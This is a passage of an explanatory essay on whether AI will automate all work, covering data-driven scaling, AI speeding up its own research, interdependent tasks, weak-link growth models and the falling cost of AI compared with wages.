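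The formula comes from scaling laws, which relate a language model's errors to the amount of data it learned from. The paper assumes that productivity is one divided by the error, perhaps raised to some power, and calls this assumption "substantial". It also leaves out a constant term in the original scaling law for language, which represents error that no amount of data removes. With that term, productivity would level off. Leaving it out may still be reasonable, because the constant partly reflects the unpredictability of text, which limits people too.

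The argument also depends on all work producing usable data, but some work, such as calming a frightened patient, leaves few records. The paper calls this a "cold start" problem and predicts that companies will overcome it by paying experts to produce examples and by recording people at work. It cites a 2026 news report that Meta would capture employees' mouse movements and keystrokes to train AI. A variant of the model accounts for tasks that leave few records by requiring a minimum amount of data before machines can do them at all. With η = 0.2, doubling a task's hurdle multiplies the data needed to get started by 32.

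Firms in the model also share all their data freely, whereas a law firm guards its clients' documents. Spillovers in the model are never harmful, but Hu and colleagues found that training on some kinds of task lowered average scores on others. On the other hand, firms in the model ignore the value of their data to everyone else. Below the threshold, a planner who considered that value would put more machines on tasks with little data, and simulations suggest that this would speed up automation. A large AI company that collects data for many tasks might do something similar.

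People would have an advantage at a new task while data about it was scarce, but would lose that advantage as data accumulated. Whether they always had something to do would depend on whether new tasks appeared faster than AI could learn them using data from older ones.

### AI research and AI-complete problems

AI research is also work that people are paid for. If AI can do it well enough, it might eventually become able to do all other work too, because AI would help to build better AI, which would then help to build still better AI. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement.

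This resembles an older idea. Since the 1980s, researchers have called a problem "AI-complete" if solving it would require solving all the central problems of AI. They borrowed the term from computer science, where a problem is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for a huge class of other problems. Mathematicians have proved how to translate every problem in that class into an NP-complete one, but AI-completeness has never had comparable proofs. It is mostly an informal judgement that a problem is as hard as any in AI.

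Popular candidates for AI-complete tasks included understanding language, translating it and recognising what is in a picture. If translation had been AI-complete, a good translation program would have been strong evidence that AI could soon do everything. But the neural translation systems of 2016 translated well and could do nothing else. The best translation systems are now general language models, which fits the idea of AI-completeness better, but these models still fail at many tasks.

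The argument from AI research requires only that a system can produce general competence, whereas solving an AI-complete problem requires the system to have it already. The argument offers a shortcut to general competence only if AI research isn't itself AI-complete. If doing the research well takes every skill that people have, AI would need general competence before it could automate the research, so automated research couldn't explain how AI acquired that competence.

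AI research may be easier to automate than most work. Much of it is writing code and running experiments on computers, and a program can often score the results. AI companies also have detailed records of how their own staff do this work, and can easily get permission to use them.

### How much AI research AI does now

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives its latest figures on how often its agents complete research tasks for its staff without human intervention. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises these results.

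Success also varied widely by type of task, even within AI research, a field that suits AI unusually well. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

These are percentages of the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they don't mean that AI does 46% of the research. Researchers presumably keep the tasks they expect agents to fail at. OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers assign could have affected the comparison. The rise in success rates would understate agents' progress if researchers handed over harder tasks as agents improved, and overstate it if researchers learned which tasks agents are good at.

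OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier report in the same series, says that people still set research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. Over the previous six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

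AI could do many research tasks without speeding up research, and the best evidence about speed comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on more than eleven weeks of work inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

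AI's effect on programmers' speed has changed rapidly. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI models from early 2025 slowed down experienced programmers working on open-source software, but more recent models speed programmers up.

### Why automated research might reach every task

Human researchers have already extended AI from board games to translation, programming and medical images. An AI able to do everything these researchers do could continue this work, and companies could run thousands of copies of it. It could look for training methods that need less data, build simulated workplaces for AI to practise in, and design better software for robots. If a shortage of chips or data slowed it down, it could work on designing chips or collecting data, since those are tasks too.

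Cotra (2026), a researcher at METR who didn't work on its assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the acceleration could compound. Better AI would speed up research, which would produce better AI sooner. Simply extrapolating this process implies superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

Cotra's estimate of how much AI already helps researchers is interesting because it separates their work from the other things that progress needs. AI improves through more computing power and through better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, doubling overall progress requires them to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods in turn takes both research labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important:

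speed of finding better methods = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, making research two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much research labour (2² = 4 and 3² = 9). Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times as much because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times from using internal models.

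However, faster research affects when full automation would happen much more clearly than whether it can happen. If human researchers would have automated every task in 200 years, automated researchers might do it in ten. But if no machine can do a certain task, or if customers insist on a person doing it, even a thousand times as much research won't change that. So the argument is most persuasive to someone who thinks the remaining tasks are merely difficult. It should also persuade someone who thinks machines could do those tasks but that automating them is too difficult for human researchers.

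### Computing power, experiments and data

The most common objection to rapid self-improvement is that faster thinking doesn't produce more chips. In *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, O’Shei (2026) argues that a team can write code and prepare experiments in hours instead of days, but still needs time on a computing cluster to find out whether an idea works. OpenAI's September report likewise calls computing power a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks diminish. It also describes a week in August when new security rules cut the computing power going to one class of models by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so researchers evidently had plenty of other uses for it.

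The shortage is less serious the more easily research labour can substitute for computing power. Cotra's formula in effect assumes that σ between them is 1, so a hundred times as much labour makes the search for better methods ten times as fast with no extra computing power. If σ were 0.5 and the two still had equal weight, even unlimited labour could only double the speed. Cotra estimates that methods are improving two to three times as fast, which is already at or above that limit and so is some evidence against so low a σ. But METR's range of uncertainty includes much smaller accelerations, and σ could fall as researchers run out of ways to reduce their need for experiments.

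In a summary of METR's assessment, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR has so far observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop research from accelerating further. Bottlenecks that don't appear when research is twice as fast could still appear when it is twenty times as fast.

Experiments in the physical world are harder to speed up than experiments on computers. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) reviews economic work in which AI speeds up the search for promising ideas but discovery still depends on the capacity to test them. If a robot had to practise a nursing task a million times and each attempt took an hour, 100 robots working around the clock would need more than a year. Ten thousand robots would need just over four days, but someone would have to build them and find somewhere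 safe for them to practise. Neither more robots nor a cleverer researcher can shorten an experiment when the result itself takes time. A trial of whether patients are healthier after five years takes at least five years.

There is also a risk that automated research will mostly improve AI at tasks where performance can already be measured. METR's estimate of a doubling applies to well-specified tasks and rests largely on an index of benchmark scores. An automated researcher that aimed to raise such scores might make AI excellent at mathematics and programming while barely improving its ability to run a company. This would resemble Farboodi and colleagues' model, in which a data-rich core builds on its own output while the periphery lags behind. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in March, Lambert (2026) accepted that AI was speeding up its own development, but found it unclear which tasks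 it would master next outside programming and using a computer through typed commands. The famous theorems that AI proved later that year added mathematics to the list, but mathematics is also a subject in which results can be checked.

Missing data may be the hardest of these obstacles for an automated researcher to overcome. The researcher can generate millions of programming problems and check the solutions, but it can't work out from first principles what a particular hospital's staff do when a patient refuses treatment. Somebody has to record what they do or let the system learn on the job.

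People can learn a job from far less data than AI needs. A new nurse doesn't need a million recorded conversations to learn how to calm a patient, so some method of learning from a few examples must exist. If automated research found a method that worked as well in machines, AI could learn a new job as an apprentice does, and the shortage of recorded examples would matter much less. Otherwise, even very fast research would be held up until people had done the remaining tasks and recorded how they did them.

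## Whether tasks can be automated one at a time

A firm can't always hand a task to a machine as soon as the machine can do it. Most tasks belong to jobs that include other tasks people still do, and somebody has to fit the machine's work together with theirs. Premise 4 of the argument for full automation is that this is no obstacle, because work is the sum of separable tasks that machines can take over one at a time.

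Tasks can be automated one at a time only if they are independent, meaning that the value, quality and difficulty of one task do not depend on who does the others. Two lorry drivers' separate routes are nearly independent. If software takes over one route, the other driver's deliveries are worth as much as before, arrive in the same condition and take the same effort. A lawyer's tasks are less independent. Negotiating a contract is worth more if someone has reviewed it properly. If software does the review and the lawyer reads only a summary, the lawyer negotiates less well than after reading the whole contract, and may need extra time to find out why the software flagged a clause.

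If AI can do eight of a job's ten equally important tasks, an exposure index scores the job at 80%. A firm could then keep one worker in five if the tasks were independent and customers bought the same amount as before. Otherwise, the score isn't enough to predict what happens to the other two tasks. Li and colleagues cite a study by Hampole and co-authors in which higher average exposure reduced the demand for labour, but exposure concentrated in a few tasks could increase it, because workers moved to the rest of their job.

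### When every step has to go well

In 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed. The economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after the seal in 1993. In this theory a product has value only if every step in making it goes well, so the qualities of the steps multiply instead of adding up. In the simplest version, each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *q*, whatever happens at the others, and the chance that the whole product succeeds is

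P = qⁿ

An AI system that gets each step of a 20-step job right 95% of the time would finish only 36% of jobs without a mistake, even though it might look nearly ready to replace a worker. At 99% reliability per step, it would finish 82%. To finish 99% of jobs correctly, it would need to be about 99.95% reliable at each step, and those last fractions of a percentage point can be very hard to gain. These figures are too pessimistic for work in which people notice and correct mistakes, as they do in most offices.

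Because the steps' reliabilities multiply, the value of doing one step well also depends on the other steps. Raising one step from 95% to 100% adds 1.9 percentage points to the chance of overall success if the other 19 steps are 95% reliable, but 4.1 points if they are 99% reliable. So when machines make some steps more reliable, good work at the other steps becomes more valuable. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes a 2015 passage in which the economist David Autor drew this conclusion and gave it as a reason why automation raises the value of the people who remain. By the same arithmetic, however, a firm has more reason to replace a person whose step is now the least reliable of the 20.

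### What workers do with the time they save

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply Kremer's idea to a worker who divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks. The quality of each task done by hand is proportional to the hours the worker spends on it, and the job's output is the product of the qualities of all the tasks. The firm can rent a machine to do any task at a fixed quality.

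For example, a lawyer might divide a 40-hour week equally among four tasks. If ten hours of work produces a quality of 1, the job's output is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If software then takes over two of the tasks, the lawyer can spend 20 hours on each of the others and do them at a quality of 2. If the software is as good as the lawyer was, output rises to 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. Even if the software is only half as good, output is still 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 1. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism. The effect is implausibly large in this example, because twice as much time seldom makes work twice as good, but a lawyer who no longer spends half the week on routine documents probably gives better advice.

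In this model, firms might also have reason to automate several tasks at once. Suppose that software for each task is as good as the lawyer was and costs the equivalent of 1.4 units of output. Automating one task gives the lawyer a third more time for each of the other three, which raises output to (4/3)³, or about 2.37. After paying for the software, the firm has 0.97 left, less than the 1 it started with. Automating two tasks raises output to 4 and leaves 1.2 after paying for both. The firm would buy no software if it considered the tasks one at a time, but it would gain by automating two together. Firms in this position might use no AI for years while its price fell steadily, and then adopt a lot of it at once.

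Automating some tasks raises the standard a machine must meet to take over the rest. Once software does three of the lawyer's four tasks, the lawyer spends the whole week on the fourth and does it four times as well as before. If software then took over the fourth task and did it only as well as the lawyer used to, output would fall by three-quarters.

On the other hand, the firm can stop paying the lawyer only when it automates the last task. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* describes a task that would cost $10 million to automate. If the job has 19 other tasks that need a person, the firm spends the money and still has to employ someone, but if this is the only task left, the firm saves the entire wage bill. A reader commented on the essay that this suggests such jobs could disappear abruptly. Workers would become more and more valuable until machines could do nearly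 everything, and then firms would suddenly have a good reason to automate the rest.

A firm that still needs people may need fewer of them. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. Gans replies in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that lawyers might instead have less work, so firms would employ fewer of them. The outcome depends largely on whether better and cheaper legal advice attracts enough new clients. Firms can also change which tasks make up a job. If AI reads scans, a hospital might ask radiologists both to supervise the software and to advise other doctors, or divide these tasks between two kinds of specialist. Either way, the job would have changed since researchers measured its exposure to AI.

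### Wages before and after the last step

Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, examines what happens to the value of human work when the last step of a task becomes automatable. In the model, a complex task has two steps, and neither can make up for a lack of the other. People and machines can replace each other within any step that machines can do. Machines can do only the first step under partial automation and both steps under full automation.

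The table below uses a simple version of the model. The elasticity of substitution (σ) between steps is 0.5, and an hour of machine work is as productive as an hour of human work on any step a machine can do. Output and wages start at 1, when as much machine work is available as human work.

| Machine work per unit of human work | Output, partial automation | Wage, partial automation | Output, full automation | Wage, full automation |
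|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5 | 1 |
| 99 | 1.98 | 3.9 | 50 | 1 |

Under partial automation, output can at most double, however many machines there are, because everyone already works on the second step. Human work is scarce, so wages rise. With nine times as much machine work as human work, people receive 90% of income. If machines can then do the second step too, output rises from 1.8 to 5, but wages fall back to 1 and people's share of income drops to 10%. In Growiec's more general model, people and machines may be imperfect substitutes, so wages need not fall all the way back, but people's share of income still shrinks towards zero as machines improve.

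In this model, wages keep rising until machines can do the last step, so rising wages are poor evidence that full automation is far away.

Growiec's real examples fit the model less well. Kodak employed up to 145,300 people in photography, while Instagram started with a team of about 15. But Instagram's users take photographs on phones, and other companies employ a great many people to make those phones. Growiec also says that Amazon, unlike the failed bookshop chain Borders, sells books without any human input, but Amazon employs more than a million people, mostly in warehouses and delivery. Instagram and Amazon each reorganised a service so that it needed less of certain kinds of work, but machines don't do every step.

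### The cost of handing work over

Somebody usually has to give a machine its work and check the result. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, study how these costs affect a job that consists of steps in a fixed order. A person can do a step by hand, or can ask AI to do it and check the output, repeating the request until the output is right. AI can also do several neighbouring steps in a row, which Demirer and colleagues call a chain, and then the person checks only the final output. The human time that a chain of *k* steps is expected to take is

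time = t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ)

where *t* is the time it takes to make one request and check the last step, and each *q* is the AI's chance of success at one step. A longer chain saves checks, but it is more likely to fail and need repeating.

Demirer and colleagues give an example with two easy steps and two hard ones. Taking the units as minutes, an easy step takes eight minutes by hand, or six minutes per attempt with AI, which succeeds 70% of the time. A hard step takes six minutes by hand, or 3.5 minutes per attempt with AI, which succeeds 30% of the time. For a single easy step, using AI takes an average of 8.6 minutes of human time (6 / 0.7), slightly longer than doing it by hand. If the easy and hard steps alternate, the firm therefore does best without AI, and the job takes 28 minutes. If the two easy steps come together, AI can do both in an average of 12.2 minutes of human time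 (6 / (0.7 × 0.7)) instead of 16, and the job takes about 24 minutes. Both jobs would get the same score on an exposure index, because they contain the same steps.

The time handovers take can also favour automation, so AI may take over some steps before it is good at them. In another of their examples, AI has only a 30% chance of success at the middle step of three, and a person does that step better. Letting AI do all three steps still takes the least human time, at 15.6 minutes. Giving each step to whichever of the two needs less human time for that step alone takes 35.4 minutes, because interrupting the chain so that a person can do the middle step takes more time than letting the AI try the whole chain about four times.

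This result depends on whether a person can tell from the final output that something went wrong earlier. That is reasonable for a program that either runs or crashes, but a lawyer may not be able to tell from a finished memo that the AI misread a clause at the start. The model also leaves out the cost of running the AI again after a failed attempt, counting only the person's time.

Data on how people use AI fit the idea of chains. Demirer and colleagues combined exposure scores with records of which O\*NET tasks people had used Anthropic's Claude for. To put the steps in order, they asked a language model to arrange each occupation's tasks, and they separately used a catalogue of 13,482 business-process steps that practitioners had already ordered. In both datasets, steps done with AI were next to each other far more often than chance would produce. Similar steps were more likely to be done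 with AI when AI also did the neighbouring steps, and workflows with scattered exposed steps used AI for fewer of them. These are correlations, and neighbouring steps may have something else in common, such as a manager who likes AI, but the pattern is hard to explain if each task is automated purely on its own merits.

Tasks can also depend on each other through learning. A junior lawyer who reviews hundreds of contracts learns which terms are worth fighting for in a negotiation. *Workflows and Automation* models jobs in which doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. Automating the first few tasks in such a group adds little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay skilled at the tasks machines can't do. Automating the rest of the group adds more, because workers no longer need the practice.

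### Bank tellers and lift operators

Bank tellers are the best-known example of workers who kept their jobs after a machine took over one of their main tasks. Cash machines spread across the United States from the 1970s, but the number of teller jobs rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010, according to the Ford School at the University of Michigan (*Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*). The economist James Bessen pointed to the opening of new branches as a major reason, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015). ATM Marketplace reports that the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 but only 13 in 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened 43% more of them in urban areas.

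Multiplying these figures gives about 7% fewer tellers in urban branches (0.65 × 1.43 ≈ 0.93), so new branches help explain why the job survived but not why it grew. Tellers' other work also mattered. They answered questions, sorted out problems and sold other services, and had more time for this once machines dispensed the money.

By contrast, a lift operator's job consisted mainly of one task, taking passengers to the right floor and opening the doors. Once automatic controls did this safely and passengers were willing to press the buttons, operators had little left to do. By Bessen's count, lift operator was the only one of about 270 occupations in the 1950 US census that automation had eliminated by the 2010s.

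Even a narrow job can take a long time to automate if it affects many other parts of a business. Telephone operators mostly connected calls, but the American telephone company AT&T took nearly 90 years to switch completely to automatic exchanges, despite having plenty of money and strong management. Connecting calls was tied to much of the company's other work, so it couldn't replace the operators without changing that work too.

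Teller employment has fallen since 2010. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a further loss of 44,700 jobs, or 13%, between 2025 and 2035, which implies that there were only about 340,000 tellers in 2025, more than 40% below the 2010 figure. Marcellus' *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* quotes the writer David Oks, who attributes the decline to smartphones. ATMs did part of the teller's job at the branch, whereas banking by phone removed most of the reasons to go there. Oks points out that Bank of America cut its staff from 288,000 in 2010 to 204,000 in 2018. Those figures cover all of the bank's employees, and the bank was also cutting costs after the financial crisis, so phones can't explain the whole reduction.

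In an August commentary in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, Schickling (2026) described AI's effect on jobs as "still in an ATM phase". If the comparison is good, it isn't entirely reassuring. Tellers' jobs were safe as long as banks needed people in branches to do the tasks that ATMs couldn't. When customers stopped needing many of those tasks, the jobs began to disappear, even though no machine had learned to do everything a teller did.

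### Weak links across the economy

Industries depend on each other much as the steps of a job do. Cheap architectural drawings don't produce more houses if there aren't enough builders. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) study an economy full of such weak links, tasks whose low output limits total output no matter how much of the other tasks gets done. They use the same kind of formula as Farboodi and colleagues to combine tasks, but assume that σ is well below 1, usually 0.3.

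The arithmetic is simplest when σ is 0.5. Total output is then

Y = 1 / (1/y₁ + 1/y₂ + … + 1/yₙ)

where each *y* is the output of one task. Take an economy with 100 tasks in which people do all the work and produce one unit of each task, so that Y is 1/100. Now suppose that machines produce an unlimited amount of 90 of the tasks. Those 90 terms fall to zero, ten remain, and Y rises to 1/10. So unlimited output on 90% of tasks makes total output only ten times as large, provided that the amount of labour on the other tasks stays the same.

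If everyone who did the 90 automated tasks moves to the remaining ten, each of these gets ten times as much labour. Y then rises to 1, which is 100 times its original value.

| Tasks with unlimited machine output | Total output if labour on the rest is fixed | Total output if all labour moves to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 2 times as large | 4 times as large |
| 90 of 100 | 10 times as large | 100 times as large |
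| 99 of 100 | 100 times as large | 10,000 times as large |

The right-hand column assumes that people are equally good at all tasks, but an accountant who loses their job would need time to retrain as a nurse, and some accountants could never do the work. The true figure would probably lie between the two columns. A lower σ makes the figures in both columns much smaller. At σ = 0.3, automating 90 tasks makes output only about 2.7 times as large if labour on the remaining tasks is fixed, and 27 times as large if all the freed labour moves to them.

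Jones and Tonetti apply this reasoning to current industries. Software makes up about 2% of US output, so unlimited free software would raise total output by only about 2% if σ were 0.5. They assume that thinking work people could do remotely at a computer accounts for a third of output. Unlimited automation of all that work would raise total output by less than 20% if σ were 0.3 and everything else stayed the same.

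Some evidence suggests that σ is below 1. The number of transistors on a computer chip has increased about 50-million-fold since the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. If businesses could easily substitute computing for other things, they would have bought so much more of it that its share would have risen. However, computers could do relatively few tasks during this period, and businesses may find it easier to substitute computing for other work when AI can do many more.

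### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti use their model to study why US businesses became more productive between 1950 and 2023. They estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. For example, a graduate today without a computer is probably not much better at writing an essay than one in 1950. Most of the growth therefore came from moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster.

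They calculate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over any new tasks, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity, which is growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain. Machines would have become very good at the tasks they already did in 1950, but the tasks they didn't do would have limited production.

The 87% is much less certain than it sounds, because no official statistics record what share of tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated them at different dates. By its estimates, the share of automated tasks in private business rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call this part of the method "heroic". If σ is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the lost growth falls to 57%. If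 firms automated tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, machines would have needed to improve hardly any faster than people, and the method no longer gives a useful figure for the lost growth.

### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which machines take over research as well as production. Automation leads to new ideas, which improve machines and lead to more automation. In one simulation, machines improve as fast as they have in US private business generally, and in the other as fast as they have in the computer industry.

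In the simulation based on private business, annual growth rises from about 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been with constant growth. In the computer-based simulation, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Incomes can't actually be infinite, so the model must leave out something that would limit growth by then, such as energy or raw materials.

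Each simulation has three versions: machines eventually do every task, people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, or people keep 3% of tasks forever. If machines do everything, growth eventually explodes, whereas if people keep 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve. But in the simulation based on private business, the three paths are almost indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so decades of growth statistics from such an economy would provide almost no evidence about whether machines will ever do everything.

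### Fast growth without full automation

Weak links limit how much partial automation can raise output, but the economy might approach that limit very quickly. In the example with σ = 0.5, automating 90 tasks made output up to 100 times as large. If that took 20 years, output would grow by about 26% a year, faster than any large economy has grown for that long, and growth would then slow sharply.

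*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* adapts a model by Tom Davidson in which AI can do more tasks as developers use more computing power to train it. Davidson's model assumes that AI eventually does every task, but the essay permanently caps the share of tasks that AI can do. With a cap of 80%, annual growth in world output peaks at 44% and stays above 10% from 2038 to 2052. With a cap of 40%, it peaks at 12%, and with a cap of 20% it never reaches 10%.

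These dates are not a useful forecast, because the essay comes from the time of GPT-4 and the modified model assumes that AI does none of the economy's tasks at the start. But the essay's main point doesn't depend on the dates, and it doesn't contradict Jones and Tonetti. In both models, the slowest tasks determine growth in the long run, and growth can speed up for decades before that even if people keep some tasks permanently. The models differ mainly in how fast machines take over the tasks they can do.

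Growth could therefore be very fast even if full automation were not close. It could also be slow even if full automation were possible, because an economy might have machines for most of its tasks but not yet for the rest.

### The reward for automating the last tasks

The weak links that limit the gains from partial automation also make the remaining tasks more valuable to automate. In the economy of 100 tasks, if workers can move freely between tasks, automating the first task so that it can be done in unlimited amounts raises total output by about 2%. Automating the 91st raises output by 23%, and automating the 99th quadruples it. Automating the last task removes the limit on output.

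Because tasks depend on each other, automating some of them makes the remaining human work more of a bottleneck. Wages for that work rise, as in Growiec's model, so even a costly machine can become worth building. Farboodi and colleagues' model of learning from data leads to a similar result, since effort shifts towards whichever complementary tasks lag behind. If tasks were independent, automating some would not raise wages for the rest in this way, and firms might reasonably stop once they had automated the easy ones.

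Dependence between tasks is therefore a good reason to expect general automation to take longer than a count of exposed tasks suggests, but not to think it will never happen. If premise 4 means that machines can take over each task without affecting the others, it is false for most jobs. But full automation doesn't require this, because machines could take over tasks in groups, or a whole job at once when the last obstacle is gone.

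A large reward doesn't guarantee success, though, and it won't help if machines can't do the task at all. The company that automates a task also gets only part of what the economy gains, so it may spend too little on trying.

Firms can sometimes avoid a task they can't automate by changing the product so that the task is no longer needed, as banks did when they moved customers to phones. Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed list of tasks, as do Demirer and colleagues, which leaves out this possibility. A model with a fixed list can therefore make a weak link look more permanent than it is. It can also leave out new weak links, such as checking AI's work, which was hardly a task until AI did enough work to need checking.

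## Whether AI can do a task more cheaply than people

Even when a machine can do a task on its own, a firm has little reason to use it if a person costs less. Premise 5 of the argument for full automation is that machines will eventually cost less than people for each task. AI prices have fallen very fast, which supports the premise. But wages can fall too, and the last improvements in accuracy can cost more than all the earlier ones.

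### When a machine is worth using

In the task model, a firm automates a task if a machine produces at least as much per dollar as a worker. Suppose a bookkeeper earns $30 an hour and checks three sets of accounts in that time, so each set costs the firm $10. An AI system does the work equally well and twice as fast, but costs $90 an hour to run, so each set costs $15. The AI can do the task, but the firm is better off with the bookkeeper.

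The firm would switch if the AI's price fell below $60 an hour. At $45 an hour, the AI checks a set of accounts for $7.50, and the bookkeeper could keep the work only by accepting less than $22.50 an hour. Lower wages can delay automation, but not for long if AI keeps getting cheaper. At a thirteenth of its original price, the AI checks a set for about $1.15, and the bookkeeper would have to work for less than $3.46 an hour, well below the US minimum wage.

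The price of running the AI is often only part of the cost. If someone paid $30 an hour has to spend five minutes checking each set of accounts, each set will cost at least $2.50 even if the AI is free. Firms may also have to pay engineers to set the system up and keep it working.

### Why the last errors cost the most

Li and colleagues estimated these costs for computer vision, which is AI that interprets images. They studied 420 O\*NET tasks that involve looking at things, such as inspecting baggage and identifying animals. In late 2023, they asked 3,778 people familiar with the occupations how often workers make mistakes at these tasks. They used the answers to set the accuracy that AI had to reach, so it only had to do as well as people.

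One way to measure the work AI saves is by how far it narrows down the possible answers. For example, suppose a zoologist must decide which of eight equally likely species an animal belongs to. Each yes-or-no question can at best halve the possibilities, so the zoologist needs three questions. If AI narrows the choice to two species, one question remains, and AI has done two-thirds of the work. Psychologists have found that people do take longer to choose when there is more uncertainty to resolve. But the last question may be much harder than the others, since two species that AI can't tell apart probably look alike to people too. In that case, the method overstates how much work AI saves.

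Making AI more accurate takes more data, longer training or a larger model, and each further increase helps less than the last. Li and colleagues measured this by training an image model in 80 different ways. They estimate that a small system can save 80% of the labour in a simple yes-or-no task, and that a system with four times the data and about 100 times the computing power for training can save 91%. When the task is to choose among 500 categories, the same increase raises the saving from 35% to 75%.

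The table below shows how such costs can make partial automation the cheapest choice. It assumes that a firm pays people $1 million a year to do a task, that AI costing $10,000 a year can do 80% of it, and that each halving of the remaining human work multiplies the AI's cost by ten. In the last column, 100 such firms share one system.

| Human work left | Cost of the AI | Total cost for one firm | Total cost for 100 firms |
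|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | $1 million | $100 million |
| 20% | $10,000 | $210,000 | $20 million |
| 10% | $100,000 | $200,000 | $10.1 million |
| 5% | $1 million | $1.05 million | $6 million |
| 2.5% | $10 million | $10 million | $12.5 million |

A single firm minimizes its costs by leaving 10% of the work to people. Reducing that share to 5% would save it $50,000 in wages but add $900,000 to the cost of the AI. The 100 firms together minimize their costs by leaving only 5% to people, because they pay for the AI once and all save on wages.

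### One firm or the whole economy

In Li and colleagues' results, how much visual work is worth automating depends heavily on how many firms share a system. If every firm has to build its own, only 10.8% of the pay for visual work is worth automating, 8.4% through partial automation and 2.4% through full automation. More than 99.99% of firms would automate none of it, because most firms are too small to recover the cost of engineers and training data. If all the firms in an industry group share a system for each task, 96.7% is worth automating. If the whole economy shares one, the figure is 99.6%, of which 95.8% is full automation.

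These results fit badly with the paper's conclusion that partial automation is often the best choice in the long run. Co-author Martin Fleming told an MIT conference that full automation is "relatively limited to a relatively small number of tasks" (Krass, *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow’s Workforce?*). That is true when each firm builds its own system. But businesses already buy general AI models that millions of customers share, and when everyone shares a system, the calculation favours full automation for nearly all visual work. The economy-wide figure is an upper bound, because it assumes one system suits everyone who does the task.

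In these figures, "full automation" covers only the visual part of a task. A van driver who inspects the van before a trip also listens to the engine and may check the tyres by hand, so a person could still be needed even if AI did all the looking. Visual work worth automating accounts for less than 4% of all US pay, even when the whole economy shares each system. Krass calls this surprisingly low, but it mostly reflects how little of people's work is visual in this sense. The study didn't estimate how much reading, writing or talking would be worth automating.

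The 420 tasks come from a 2024 study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and co-authors. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, cite its estimate that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. (Neil Thompson co-wrote both vision studies.) That estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it came from a time when a firm usually had to train a separate vision system for each task. General models can now interpret many kinds of image without special training. The price of AI has also fallen by much more than half each year.

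### How fast AI is getting cheaper

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. For example, in January 2025 a new OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for four hundredths of a cent a question. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the prices of electricity, computing, batteries and DNA sequencing never fell this fast.

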